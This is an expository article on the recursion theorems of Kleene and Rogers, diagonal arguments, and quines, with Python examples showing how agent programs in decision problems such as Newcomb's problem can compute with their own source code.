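# Recursion theorems, diagonalization and agent programs that refer to themselves

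## Programs as data, and the two readings of the diagonal argument

In computability theory, the recursion theorems are results about programs that compute with their own source code. Stephen Kleene published the first of them in 1938. It states that for any computable function of a source code and an input, some program computes that function from its own source code and its input. Hartley Rogers later recast the result as a statement about transformations of programs. The diagonal lemma, from Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness, is the counterpart for sentences of arithmetic. All of these results use the diagonal argument, a short calculation that Georg Cantor used in 1891 to show that some infinite collections are larger than others.

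Decision theorists came to these theorems through a puzzle about agents. Suppose an agent is a computer program, and its situation includes a second copy of the program or somebody who has read the code and predicts the output. How good an action is then depends on what the program outputs, but the program is supposed to output the best action. This specification is circular, so it is not obvious that anyone can write a program that meets it, or that such a program would ever output an action.

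### Source codes and the functions they compute

A program is a text, so it can be the input of another program. The examples here are in Python and use its shortest kind of program text, the `lambda` expression, which describes a function without naming it. Python's built-in `eval` turns such a text into a working function.

```python
e = "lambda x: x + 1"    # a source code
eval(e)(4)               # the function it computes, at input 4: gives 5
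```

Computers store text as bytes, so the text `e` is also a 36-digit whole number, and anyone can recover the text from the number. Logicians call this number the program's *index*, which is interchangeable with its source code. The notation φ_e means the function that program e computes, so in the example φ_e(4) = 5. Many programs compute the same function. The program `lambda x: 1 + x` has different source code from `e`, and therefore a different index, but the two programs agree on every input.

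Some programs never finish on some inputs. The next one looks for half of x by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on.

```python
from itertools import count
half = "lambda x: next(k for k in count() if 2 * k == x)"
```

At input 10 it stops with 5, but at input 7 it searches forever, so the function it computes has no value there. A function that may lack a value on some inputs is a *partial function*, and one with a value on every input is *total*. The equals sign needs a convention for partial functions. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) uses the usual convention, under which two expressions are equal when both have the same value or when neither has a value. The second case determines what happens to some of the agents below.

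A *universal program* is an interpreter. It takes any source code e and any input x, and runs the one on the other.

```python
U = "lambda e, x: eval(e)(x)"
eval(U)("lambda x: x + 1", 4)    # gives 5
```

If e runs forever on x, then so does U. The universal program does not check in advance whether the program it interprets will stop.

The last tool is the *s-m-n theorem*, named after Kleene's notation for the numbers of inputs involved. According to this theorem, a mechanical edit to a program's text can fix the value of one of the program's inputs.

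```python
def s(e, a):
    return f"lambda y: ({e})({a!r}, y)"
```

The function `s` takes the two-input program `lambda x, y: x * y` and the value 3, and returns the text `lambda y: (lambda x, y: x * y)(3, y)`, a one-input program that triples its input. In general, φ_{s(e,a)}(y) = φ_e(a, y). Because `s` only edits e and never runs it, `s` always finishes, even when e does not. The value a can be any data, including source code, and Kleene's theorem depends on being able to use e itself as a.

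Jones makes the same edit in a small language of assignments by deleting the variable q from the list of inputs and inserting a line at the top that assigns the chosen value to q. Jones points out that, in programmers' terms, a universal program is a self-interpreter and `s` is a program specialiser. A programming language that has both and can express every computable function is called *acceptable*, and Rogers proved that a computable function can translate programs between any two acceptable languages. So the choice of Python does not matter, except that a real Python interpreter can run out of memory or time where the idealised one would keep going.

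### Cantor's table

We can write three functions, each with value 0 or 1 at the inputs 0, 1 and 2, as the rows of a table.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| row 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| row 2 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The diagonal, in bold, is 0, 1, 0. Flipping each entry gives a function h with the values 1, 0, 1. This h is not in the table, because it differs from row 0 at x = 0, from row 1 at x = 1 and from row 2 at x = 2. Counting also shows that a function is missing, since there are eight such functions and only three rows. But flipping the diagonal also works on infinite tables, where counting rows is not enough to show this. Adding h as a fourth row does not complete the table, because the larger table also has a fourth column and so a new diagonal entry to flip. Higuchi (2026) observes in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that the same argument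 applies to each new row at its own diagonal entry.

Cantor's version concerned the real numbers between 0 and 1. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* reprints a translation in which Cantor supposes that one function of two variables, x and z, yields every 0-or-1-valued function of x, each for its own choice of z. He then takes a function of x that differs from the two-variable function wherever x and z are equal, so no choice of z can produce it.

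Yanofsky shows that the argument works with any selection of entries that takes one from each column and includes at least one from each row, so the diagonal is only a convenient choice. In the table above, one could flip the entries in row 1 at x = 0, row 2 at x = 1 and row 0 at x = 2. The resulting row, 0, 1, 0, is also missing from the table. The diagonal has a special meaning when the rows and columns are both programs, because the entry in row e and column e is then the output of program e on its own source code.

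### Lawvere's theorem

The calculation also works for values other than 0 and 1. Let A be the set of labels for both the rows and the columns, let B be the set of possible values, and write E(a, x) for the entry in row a and column x. Let g be any map from B to B. A *fixed point* of g is a value b with g(b) = b. The flip, g(v) = 1 − v on the values 0 and 1, has no fixed point.

Apply g along the diagonal to get the function h(x) = g(E(x, x)). Suppose that h is one of the rows, say row a, so that E(a, x) = h(x) for every x. Now put x = a:

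E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)).

The entry where row a crosses column a is therefore a fixed point of g. That is the whole proof, and one can draw two conclusions from it:

- If some map g of the values has no fixed point, then h cannot be a row, and the list of functions is incomplete.
- If the list is complete, meaning that every function from A to B is a row, then every map g of the values has a fixed point.

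The first reading is Cantor's argument. The second is the set version of a theorem that F. William Lawvere published in 1969 in a much more general algebraic setting. Each follows from the other by contraposition, and Lawvere describes the diagonal argument as "just the contrapositive of our theorem" in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (2006), a reprint of the 1969 paper. In practice, people use the first reading to show that something does not exist, and the second to construct something and find its location in the table.

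For plain sets, if B contains two different values b₀ and b₁, the map that sends b₀ to b₁ and everything else to b₀ has no fixed point, so by the first reading no table lists all the functions from A to B. Higuchi concludes that a complete table exists only when A is nonempty and B has exactly one element, in which case the theorem is true but useless. The theorem becomes useful when the table needs to list only the functions in some restricted class, such as the computable ones, and g also comes from a restricted class. The proof still works in this setting because the only row it uses is the one for h. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* mentions a positive example, the fixed-point combinator of the untyped lambda calculus, which is a single expression that produces a fixed point of any function it is applied to.

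### Functions that always halt, and programs that may not

Total computable functions fall under the first reading. Suppose a program F always halts and its rows F(0, x), F(1, x), F(2, x), ... include every total computable function with values 0 and 1. Then h(n) = 1 − F(n, n) is computable by running F and subtracting, and it is total because F is. So h would have to be some row k, which gives F(k, k) = 1 − F(k, k). Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this equation, so no such F exists. It follows that a language in which every program halts cannot express its own interpreter, as long as it can express copying an input and subtracting from 1.

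For programs that may fail to halt, the table does exist, and the universal program computes it. Row e is φ_e, and every partial computable function appears as a row. Applying the same diagonal construction to this table produces no contradiction.

```python
d = "lambda x: 1 - eval(x)(x)"
eval(d)(d)    # never returns a value
```

The program d takes a source code, runs it on itself and subtracts the result from 1. Being a program, d is a row of the table. Where row d crosses column d the equation is φ_d(d) = 1 − φ_d(d), and by the convention for partial functions the equation holds, because neither side has a value. To find φ_d(d) the machine must first find φ_d(d), and so on without end. (Real Python gives up with a recursion error.)

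We can count "no value" as a third possible table entry, next to 0 and 1. The flip then has a fixed point, since 1 minus no value is no value. A map that sends 0 to 1, 1 to 0, and "no value" to 0 has no fixed point, but no program can compute it. A program that outputs 0 while its input computation runs forever does so without using that computation's result, so it would also output 0 if the result were going to arrive later. A computable map of the three entries therefore either sends "no value" to itself or is constant, and in both cases it has a fixed point.

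To do better, the program would have to determine whether another computation halts. Turing's halting theorem shows, by another diagonal argument, that no program can do this in general. If a total program H correctly reported whether program e halts on input x, we could write a program D that, on input n, halts if H reports that program n does not halt on n, and loops otherwise. Given its own source code as input, D would halt exactly when H reports that it does not, contradicting the assumption that H is correct.

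When the values are 0 and 1, the second reading may yield only a program that never halts. It yields more in Rogers's theorem, where the entries of the table are whole program behaviours, so the fixed point is a program.

### Agent programs, world programs and decision equations

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) sets up decision problems with two Python functions. The *agent program* `agent()` returns a number that encodes an action. The *world program* `world()` takes no input, calls `agent()` and returns the payoff. More generally, a world program may contain the agent's code, call it, or predict its output in some other way.

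The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent may take one closed box, or that box together with an open one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if the prediction was that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. With 1 for taking the closed box and 2 for taking both, the world program is:

```python
def world():
    closed = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1_000_000
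    return closed + (1_000 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to `agent()` is the prediction and the second is the act. Vladimir_Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, stresses that `world()` has no parameter anywhere. Substituting the agent's code for the two calls gives a constant program, whose text alone determines its output. In a variant, the predictor runs `agent2()`, which always gives the same output as `agent()` but does not otherwise resemble it, so searching the world's code for copies of the agent would miss the prediction.

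The agent must choose an output that makes `world()` large, and computing `world()` includes computing that output. A *decision equation* defines an agent's output by a rule that refers to that agent or its output. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai asks how a decision algorithm with access to its own source code S and a record X of its memories and sensory data should choose an output Y. "Run S" is not an acceptable answer. One reason is that if `agent()` begins by calling `world()` to find the payoff, `world()` calls `agent()`, which calls `world()` again, and `agent()` never returns an action.

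The result now depends on what the unknown in the equation is. In an *equation for a value*, the unknown is an output, such as an action a. Suppose there is a correct forecast of the agent's action, and the agent takes this forecast as given and chooses the action that has the highest payoff against it. The agent's choice must then equal the forecast. Three payoff rules over the actions 1 and 2 give three different outcomes.

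| Payoff rule | Decision equation | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, contents of the closed box held fixed | a = 2 | 2 |
| A prize if the action matches the forecast | a = a | 1 and 2 |
| A prize if the action differs from the forecast | a = 3 − a | none |

In the first row, taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the forecast was, so the only consistent action is 2, and the payoff is $1,000. (An agent that let the forecast vary with its action would compare $1,000,000 with $1,000 and choose 1. How to set up the equation is disputed.) In the last row, no action is consistent, because 1 would have to equal 2. The number 1.5 solves the equation in ordinary arithmetic, but it is not an action. The map a → 3 − a is Cantor's flip with the values renamed. Systems with several unknowns also vary in how many solutions they have. Higuchi works through the pair x = (p or y), y = (q and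 x) over the truth values 0 and 1, which has two solutions when p = 0 and q = 1, and one otherwise.

In an *equation for a program* the unknown is a source code e, and the equation prescribes how φ_e is to behave in terms of e. Kleene's theorem always supplies a solution, provided that the rule is computable. This holds for the rule in the last row of the table too, and in Python the program is easy to write, because Python functions may call themselves by name:

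```python
def agent():
    return 3 - agent()
```

This program satisfies the rule that its output equals 3 minus its output, in the sense that neither side has a value. It cannot halt with an action v, because v would then equal 3 − v, and no action satisfies that equation. So a proof that an agent program with a given circular specification exists does not show that the program ever acts.

A solution to the value equation also doesn't guarantee that the program returns an action. The rule a = a allows both actions, but the most literal program for it, `def agent(): return agent()`, runs forever and returns neither. To get an action from a circular specification, the builder has to use the agent's source code in some way other than running it and waiting for the answer.

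## Writing a program that computes with its own source code

An agent that uses its own source code must first have that code as data. The program cannot contain a complete copy of itself between quotation marks, because if the program has n characters, the copy and the quotation marks would take up n + 2.

The same difficulty appears when one tries to write the program step by step. In Python, `print("hello")` prints `hello` but not the call to `print`. Quoting the whole program inside another `print` gives `print('print("hello")')`, which prints the first program but not its own outer call. Stanford University's *Quines* points out that adding more layers never helps, because the output always lacks the outermost one.

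The length argument only rules out a program that contains a verbatim copy of its own text. A program can still compute its own text, since a short program can have a long output.

### A template used twice

A *quine* is a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a page of lecture notes, contains this one in Python:

```python
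s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of 20 characters under the name `s`. In the second line, the operator `%` fills a value into a template. The template contains three codes:

- `%r` marks the place for the value. Python inserts the value in quoted form, the way a programmer would type it in source code.
- `%%` stands for one percent sign.
- `\n` stands for a line break, so these two typed characters count as one character of the template.

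The expression `s % s` fills the template with the template itself. Python copies `s = `, puts the quoted template in place of `%r`, and so produces the first line of the program. It then copies the line break and the remaining characters, with `%%` reduced to `%`, and so produces the second line. The result has 40 characters, twice as many as the template. (The command `print` adds a line break at the very end, which the counts here leave out.)

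In `s % s`, Python carries out the format codes in the template on the left, which serves as instructions, and only quotes the template on the right, which serves as data. The program needs the template to print its second line, and it must also print the template itself. It does not need a second template for this, because it can quote the first one, so there is no regress.

A guide to quines at the École normale supérieure in Paris describes the general scheme of dividing a program into code and data that represent the code. The code uses the data twice, first to print the code and then to print the data. John von Neumann had already used this division in his design for a self-reproducing machine, in which one part builds whatever a set of instructions describes and another part copies the instructions. Stanford University illustrates the design with an architect who wants to duplicate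 a studio, including the blueprint inside it. The blueprint doesn't need to contain a picture of itself if it includes a photocopier, because the builders can then copy the blueprint and leave the copy in the new studio.

Douglas Hofstadter introduced the name "quine" in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Quine had written a paradoxical sentence that refers to itself without a word such as "this": "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation. The phrase appears once in quotation marks, as data, and once without them, as text to read and apply.

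### A program that measures itself

An agent rarely needs to print its own source code, but it may need to compute with it. The next program computes the length of its own source code.

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s))'
print(len(s % s))
```

We can count the characters by hand.

| Part of the program | Characters |
|---|---|
| `s = `, with the space at the end | 4 |
| opening quotation mark | 1 |
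| `s = %r` | 6 |
| `\n`, as typed | 2 |
| `print(len(s %% s))` | 18 |
| closing quotation mark | 1 |
| line break between the two lines | 1 |
| `print(len(s % s))` | 17 |
| **Total** | **50** |

The program prints 50. To get this program from the quine, a programmer has to insert `len` in both the second line and the template. If the programmer inserts it only in the second line, `s % s` is still the text of the original quine. The new program then has 45 characters but prints 40, the length of the quine.

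Any other computation can replace `len`. ENS mentions a program that prints its own MD5 checksum, a short code computed from a text, and notes that writing this program is much easier than finding a file that contains its own checksum. Writing a checksum v into a file changes the file and therefore its checksum. In the terms of the previous section, v has to solve an equation for a value, which may have no solution, while the program that computes its own checksum solves an equation for a program.

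### Kleene's theorem

Kleene's theorem states that such a program exists for every computable rule. Let f(x, y) be a computable function whose first input is a source code. Then there is a program e such that, for every input y,

φ_e(y) = f(e, y).

The programmer writes f as if the program's own text were passed in as x, and the theorem gives a program e that needs only y as input. The equation uses the convention for partial functions, so if f(e, y) is undefined, e does not halt on y.

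*Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* (Kavvos, 2016) gives a short version of the proof that needs only the function s of the s-m-n theorem. This function satisfies φ_{s(x,a)}(y) = φ_x(a, y), so s(x, x) is the program x with its own text fixed as its first input.

1. The function that takes x and y to f(s(x, x), y) is computable, because s and f are. Let d be a program for it, so that φ_d(x, y) = f(s(x, x), y) for all x and y.
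2. Let e = s(d, d).
3. For every y, φ_e(y) = φ_{s(d,d)}(y), by the choice of e.
4. This equals φ_d(d, y), by the s-m-n theorem.
5. This equals f(s(d, d), y), by the choice of d with x = d.
6. This equals f(e, y), because s(d, d) is e.

Given a text x, the program d fills x into x itself and computes f for the resulting program, s(x, x). It does not contain its own text, and x becomes d only in step 2. This is the diagonal construction again. In a table whose entry in row x and column a is the program s(x, a), the programs s(x, x) form the diagonal, and e is the entry in row d and column d.

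Each part of the proof has a counterpart in the program that prints 50. The string `s` in that program is a template, not the function s of the proof.

| In the proof | In the program |
|---|---|
| x, a program that still lacks its first input | a template with `%r` where a text belongs |
| s(x, x) | `s % s` |
| f | `len` |
| d | the template stored under the name `s` |
| e = s(d, d) | the complete program of 50 characters |

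The input y has no counterpart, because the program takes no input. Different choices of f give different programs e, and Jones works through several.

| f(x, y) | What the program e does |
|---|---|
| x | outputs its own text for every input |
| 1 if y = x, otherwise 0 | recognises its own text |
| y | returns its input, after building a copy of its text that it never uses |
| φ_y(x) | runs the program y on the text of e |
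| φ_x(y) | runs forever |

In the last row, the theorem implies only that φ_e(y) = φ_e(y), which is true of every program. The program that the proof constructs never halts, because it obtains its own text and interprets it on y, which starts the same process again. The rule a = a gave the same result in the previous section.

### A translator that needs no interpreter

The proof also shows how to find e. Given a program for f, a computer can write down d and substitute d into itself. This translator takes a few lines of Python. It uses both the function `s` from the previous section and the text of `s`, because d has to carry out the substitution itself.

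```python
s_text = "lambda x, a: f'lambda y: ({x})({a!r}, y)'"

def kleene(p):                # p is the source code of f
    d = f"lambda x, y: ({p})(({s_text})(x, x), y)"
    return s(d, d)

e = kleene("lambda x, y: x == y")
eval(e)(e)                    # True
eval(e)("lambda y: y")        # False
```

The program e returns `True` when its input is its own source code and `False` for any other text. Like `s`, the translator only edits text, so it always halts. Kavvos states this effective form as a separate theorem: there is a total computable function h such that φ_{h(p)}(y) = φ_p(h(p), y) for every program p. In *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, Fenner (2024) constructs the same translator for Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape.

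The `eval` in the last two lines only runs the finished program. The construction uses no interpreter, since d contains the code of f and of the substitution, and d handles x as text without running it. Jones carries out the proof in a language that has only assignments and three list operations, with no loops or tests. The finished program begins with a few assignments that rebuild its own text and store it in the variable q, and then continues with the code for f. Because the proof needs substitution but no universal program, it also works in some languages in which every program halts.

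If f has to run the text x, it needs an interpreter, and Jones says this is the case in perhaps most applications. A program can compute factorials this way without built-in recursion. For an input n above 0, f interprets x on n − 1 and multiplies the result by n. The theorem guarantees the right answer, but Jones reports that the program takes exponential time. The interpreted program contains an interpreter, which has to interpret the next copy, and so on through n levels.

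Self-reference takes extra computation even without an interpreter. Fenner stresses that no Turing machine starts with its own description on the tape. The machine must first compute the description, and only then begins its task. A simple optimiser can sometimes remove this phase. Jones describes one that Guillaume Bonfante added to the substitution step. It deletes code whose result the program never uses, and for the rule f(x, y) = y it removed all the unnecessary copying.

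### Other ways to supply the text

A programmer could also use simpler methods than Kleene's construction to give an agent its source code. Every method depends on some assumption, and an agent with an incorrect copy of its code may keep running without any sign of an error.

This method requires the substitution to quote text correctly. The ENS guide's first attempt at a quine in C inserts a stored text as it stands, which fails because the text contains backslashes that need further backslashes in front of them. A similar mistake in Python is to use `%s`, which inserts a text unchanged, and type the quotation marks by hand.

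```python
s = "s = '%s'\nprint(len(s %% s))"
print(len(s % s))
```

This program has 52 characters and prints 51. The source code contains the two characters `\n`, but the text the program computes contains a single line break in their place. Nothing in the output reveals the error. If the program printed the text instead of its length, the output would not be valid Python.

Editing a correct program can also make its description of itself false. If someone adds a space at the end of the first line of the 50-character program, the program has 51 characters but still prints 50, because it never inspects the code that is running. It computes a text, and we know that this text is its own source only because of how the program was built.

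**Read from a file.** The Python program `print(len(open(__file__).read()))` opens its own source file and counts the characters. This is shorter than any quine and avoids the problem of quoting. But, as the ENS guide notes, a program may be unable to locate its source file, it may have access only to a compiled version, or the language may forbid such access. Python also loads a program when it starts, so if somebody edits the file while an agent is running, the agent will read code that differs from what it is running. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may run the agent's code on another computer, where the file is missing or different. The prediction and the act would then be computed from different data. An agent with a built-in text computes the same text on both computers.

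If x is **passed as an argument**, the builder leaves the rule f unchanged and the caller supplies x. The agent has to trust the caller because, according to the University of Waterloo notes, the description it receives could belong to any other machine. The agent could check the argument against its real source code only if it got that code from somewhere else. The method also changes the decision problem. The world program for Newcomb's problem calls `agent()` twice without arguments. If each call had to supply a text, the two texts could differ, and the agent might then take both boxes after a correct run of its code had predicted that it would take one.

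Some languages have a built-in way to refer to the running program. Jones describes an experimental language from 1989 with a constant, written `*`, whose value is the text of the running program. The designers could add it easily because an interpreter always has access to the program it interprets. They also let programs call the running interpreter directly, which reduced the time to compute factorials from exponential to linear. However, every program in the language then runs through the interpreter, which slows them all down. Many widely used languages let programs inspect parts of their own code. Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, warns that these facilities "lead to pernicious bugs" and that their theory is still poorly understood.

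The built-in method seems best for a decision problem that consists of a fixed program text, because it adds no file, caller or special language feature to the problem.

### Why quines are much alike

Programmers have written quines in many languages, and most follow the same plan. Moss (2023), in *Algebra of Self-Expression*, offers an explanation of why they are "pretty much the same, except for inessential details". He studies a very small system of programs that act on a register, which stores text. The system has an empty program and an instruction, here called `diag`. One program can follow another, and one program can run with the text of another in the register.

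The instruction `diag` looks at the text in the register and places in front of it an instruction to write that text. If the register contains `sit`, the result is `write "sit", sit`. Applying `diag` to its own text gives

```text
write "diag", diag
```

This is a quine. If the register starts empty, the first instruction writes `diag` into it, and the second places `write "diag"` in front. Moss proves that it is the only quine in the system apart from the empty program, if we count two programs as the same when the system's equations simplify them to the same form.

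The proof counts how often `diag` occurs. Moss first shows that every non-empty quine, in simplified form, consists of `diag` applied to some non-empty program u. If u contains `diag` n times, the quine contains it n + 1 times. Running the quine on an empty register gives the same result as applying u to itself. That expression contains `diag` 2n times, and simplifying it never lowers the number. Since a quine outputs itself, n + 1 is at least 2n, so n is at most 1. The only non-empty program u that satisfies this is `diag` alone.

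Moss then adds a separate instruction that turns a text into a program for writing it. The larger system still has only one non-empty quine, but it also has pairs of different programs that print each other, and cycles of every length. Removing `diag` while keeping the writing instruction leaves no non-empty quine. So in this setting quotation is not enough for a non-empty quine, and the program also has to use the same text in two roles.

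The theorem still allows a real language to have more than one quine, because, as Moss points out, his expressions can correspond to actual programs in many ways. A programmer can also add data, such as an extra stored string, that the quine copies to its output but does not use to print its code. The ENS guide calls such data introns, after the parts of a genome that do not code for proteins. A more serious limit is that the theorem does not cover string substitution. Moss remarks that the Python quines he has seen online all use it, and so does the two-line quine above. That quine clearly resembles `write "diag", diag`, but no proof yet classifies quines that use string substitution.

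There is a related difference between two proofs of Kleene's theorem. In Kleene's own proof, the self-reference comes from s(x, x), where an edit puts a program's text into that program. In a second proof, which Moss published in 2006 and which Fenner also uses, it comes from running a program on its own text. One constructs a program q that turns any program x into a program φ_q(x) with the behaviour

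φ_{φ_q(x)}(y) = f(φ_x(x), y).

Putting x = q and e = φ_q(q) gives φ_e(y) = f(e, y). Jones tried both constructions in Moss's language 1#, whose programs are strings of the symbols 1 and #. The resulting programs worked in essentially the same way, first copying their own text and then applying the code for f to it. With Moss's construction, even a small program took 20,000 to 40,000 steps to copy itself, and Kleene's ran about half as fast.

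### Does a quine leave out its interpreter?

The Python quine prints 40 characters, but these do nothing without the Python interpreter, a much larger program that carries out `%` and `print`. One could object that the quine reproduces only a small part of what it needs to run. The ENS guide compares the data in a quine to a cell's DNA, which is inert without a cell to use it, and the comparison also fits the whole quine.

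The objection does not affect the theorem, although it is correct about physical machines. Kavvos fixes the programming language, and with it the meaning of φ, before stating the theorem. The theorem concerns the source code e of a program in that language, and e does not include the interpreter. A program can therefore output all of e without outputting the interpreter.

Some self-printing programs rely on the interpreter to supply their source code. The language BASIC has a command `LIST` that prints the whole current program, so the one-line program `10 LIST` prints itself. Stanford University rules this program out, arguing that the value of an expression should depend only on the values of its parts, while the effect of `LIST` depends on the program around it. The two-line Python quine passes this test. If somebody copies its two lines into a longer program, the lines still print the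 same 40 characters, which are no longer the complete text of the program.

The construction works without Python's convenient way of quoting text. The University of Waterloo notes prove the theorem for Turing machines, which only move along a tape and read and write single symbols. Their machine runs three smaller machines, P, R and M, in turn, and M carries out the task. P writes a description of R and M on the tape. R uses this description to compute the description of P, which it adds in front. M then starts with a complete description of all three machines.

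A builder who wants the interpreter to be part of the program's text can apply the theorem at a lower level. A Python interpreter and a Python program together form a single machine-code program. Machine code also meets the conditions of Kleene's theorem, at least with unlimited memory, so there is a machine-code program that contains an interpreter and computes with its entire code, interpreter included. The processor that runs the machine code is still not part of the text. Moving to a lower level changes what counts as the program, but some rule for running it always remains outside it.

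This matters for an agent that draws conclusions from its source code. The text e alone does not determine what e outputs, because the same text could do different things in different languages. The builder therefore has to include in f some information about the language, such as the text of a universal program. Kleene's theorem guarantees that the agent computes with the correct e, but not that this additional information is correct. If the universal program in f treats some instruction differently from the machine that runs the agent, the agent can have an exact copy of its source code and still mispredict its own output.

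## Finding a program that a transformation leaves unchanged in behaviour

Kleene's theorem applies when the builder can write down what the agent should do with its own source code. Sometimes the builder instead has a *transformation*, a function F that takes the source code of one agent and returns the source code of another. For instance, F(x) might be an agent that takes the best action against a correct forecast of agent x. To get an agent that takes the best action against a correct forecast of itself, the builder needs a program e that behaves the same as F(e).

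Hartley Rogers's 1967 textbook contains the theorem that such a program exists. For every total computable transformation F there is a program e with

φ_e = φ_{F(e)}.

On every input, e and F(e) either return the same value or both never return one. Such a program e is a *fixed point* of F. F may return any text, because text that is not a valid program counts as a program that never returns a value.

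In Lawvere's theorem, a fixed point satisfies g(b) = b exactly. Here, e and F(e) must compute the same function, but their texts can be completely different. Terwijn (2024) points out in *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory* that e need not equal F(e).

### From Kleene's theorem to Rogers's

Kavvos derives the theorem from Kleene's in a few lines, following a textbook by Jones. Let

f(x, y) = φ_{F(x)}(y).

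This function is computable. Given x and y, a program can compute the text F(x) and then use the universal program to run that text on y. Kleene's theorem now supplies a program e such that, for every y,

φ_e(y) = f(e, y) = φ_{F(e)}(y).

In Python, the translator `kleene` from the previous section does most of the work.

```python
def rogers(F):                # F is the source code of the transformation
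    return kleene(f"lambda x, y: eval(({F})(x))(y)")
```

The call to `eval` is the universal program. When e runs on an input y, it computes its own text, applies F to that text, and interprets the resulting program on y. Kleene's construction needed no interpreter, but e needs one because it has to run whatever program F returns. This is why Rogers's theorem, unlike Kleene's, can fail in a language where every program halts.

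The function `rogers` only edits text, so it always halts, and a builder can compute a fixed point from the source code of F. If F fails to halt on some texts, `rogers` still returns a program e. This program behaves like F(e) if F halts on e, and otherwise runs forever on every input.

Kleene's theorem also follows from Rogers's. Let p be a program for f, and let F(x) = s(p, x), the program p with x fixed as its first input. A fixed point e of this transformation satisfies φ_e(y) = φ_{s(p,e)}(y) = f(e, y). The two theorems are therefore equivalent in every acceptable programming language. Kavvos reports that this equivalence can fail in languages that are not acceptable, since Riccardi found in 1980 a numbering of the computable functions that has Rogers's fixed points but lacks Kleene's.

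Terwijn gives a direct proof, which closely resembles Moss's proof of Kleene's theorem. It uses a table whose entry in row a and column x is the text φ_a(x). Applying F to the diagonal entries gives F(φ_x(x)). Computing this might never finish, so the proof uses a program b that postpones the computation. On input x, b only writes the text of a program that, given an input y, runs x on x, applies F to the result, and runs the program this produces on y. Let e be φ_b(b), the program that b writes on input b. Then e behaves like F(φ_b(b)), which is F(e).

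According to Terwijn, Kleene found the fixed-point theorem in the lambda calculus, where it arises naturally, and translated it into computability theory. The proof takes up two cryptic lines in his 1938 paper on notations for infinite ordinal numbers.

### Four transformations of an agent

Let an agent be a program that takes an observation y and returns action 1 or action 2. The following transformations of agents are total and computable, so each has a fixed point.

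One simple transformation adds 1 to a program's source code, treating the text as a number whose digits are its characters. This replaces the last character with the next one in the computer's character table. The agent `lambda y: 1` becomes `lambda y: 2`, which returns a different value, so it is not a fixed point. But `lambda y: 1 # a` is a fixed point. It becomes `lambda y: 1 # b`, and both programs always return 1 because Python ignores everything after `#`. As Higuchi notes of this example, no number equals its own successor, so e and F(e) are never the same text here.

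If a transformation replaces every agent with one that always returns 1, its fixed points are all the programs that return 1 on every input, however they are written.

If the transformation leaves the agent unchanged, then F(x) = x and every program is a fixed point, including the agent that always returns 1, the agent that always returns 2, and a program that never halts.

One transformation makes an agent return the other of its two actions, numbered 1 and 2. The new agent runs the old one and subtracts its action from 3. A fixed point must satisfy φ_e(y) = 3 − φ_e(y) for every y. No whole number equals 3 minus itself, so the fixed points are exactly the programs that return no value on any input.

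Three of these transformations are short enough to write in Python.

```python
always_1 = "lambda x: 'lambda y: 1'"
same     = "lambda x: x"
other    = "lambda x: f'lambda y: 3 - ({x})(y)'"

eval(rogers(always_1))(0)     # gives 1
```

The fixed point that `rogers` constructs is not always the one a builder would have chosen.

| Transformation | All fixed points | The one that `rogers` constructs |
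|---|---|---|
| add 1 to the source code | programs that behave like their successor | returns no value |
| always return 1 | programs that return 1 on every input | returns 1 |
| leave alone | all programs | runs forever |
| return the other action | programs that never return a value | runs forever |

The transformation that adds 1 changes the closing bracket at the end of the constructed text to an asterisk, the next character in the table, so the result is not valid Python. The program e stops with an error when it tries to run this result. Neither e nor its successor returns a value, so e is a fixed point. For `same`, e interprets itself without end, like the program that Kleene's theorem gave for the rule φ_x(y). The program for `other` also interprets itself without end, with a subtraction pending at each level.

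Rogers's theorem thus solves the equation for a program in all four cases, but it does not solve the equation for a value in the cases of `other` (a = 3 − a) and `same` (a = a).

The transformation that adds 1 also differs from the rest because it can turn programs that behave alike into programs that behave differently. The programs `lambda y: 1` and `lambda y: 1 # a` behave alike, but adding 1 turns the first into an agent that returns 2 and the second into an agent that returns 1. Kavvos calls a transformation *extensional* if programs that behave alike still behave alike after it is applied. Rogers's theorem does not require the transformation to be extensional. Kavvos gives an example of a non-extensional transformation that adds 1 to even source codes and subtracts 1 from odd ones. He remarks that the practical use of such fixed points is still unclear, apart from diagonal arguments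 and programs that inspect themselves.

### Choosing among fixed points

Every transformation of this kind has infinitely many fixed points. Suppose F had only finitely many. Choose a program c whose behaviour differs from all of theirs, and let G be the transformation that sends each of them to c and otherwise agrees with F. G is still total and computable, so it has a fixed point e. None of F's fixed points behaves like c, so e is not one of them. Then G(e) = F(e), so e is another fixed point of F, which is a contradiction.

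These infinitely many programs may still share one behaviour, as they do for `always_1` and often do for ordinary recursive definitions. Any fixed point of the factorial definition from the previous section returns 1 on input 0, so it must return 1 on input 1, 2 on input 2, 6 on input 3, and so on. Keller (2010) notes in the lecture slides *The Recursion Theorem* that the factorial function is the only one that satisfies the definition.

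The definition of the factorial determines every value because the value at n depends only on the value at a smaller number. Under `same` and `other`, the value at y depends on the value at the same y. A builder can't always avoid this kind of dependence, because in Newcomb's problem the predictor forecasts the same decision that the agent is making.

When there are several behaviours to choose from, mathematicians often take the *least* fixed point, which has a value only where all the others have that same value. Kleene's first recursion theorem, a different result from the one above, always produces the least fixed point, but it applies only to extensional transformations. Kavvos shows that the construction with self-reference, which also handles non-extensional transformations, does not always produce the least one. The least fixed point can be a poor choice for an agent. For `same`,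 it is the program that never returns an action.

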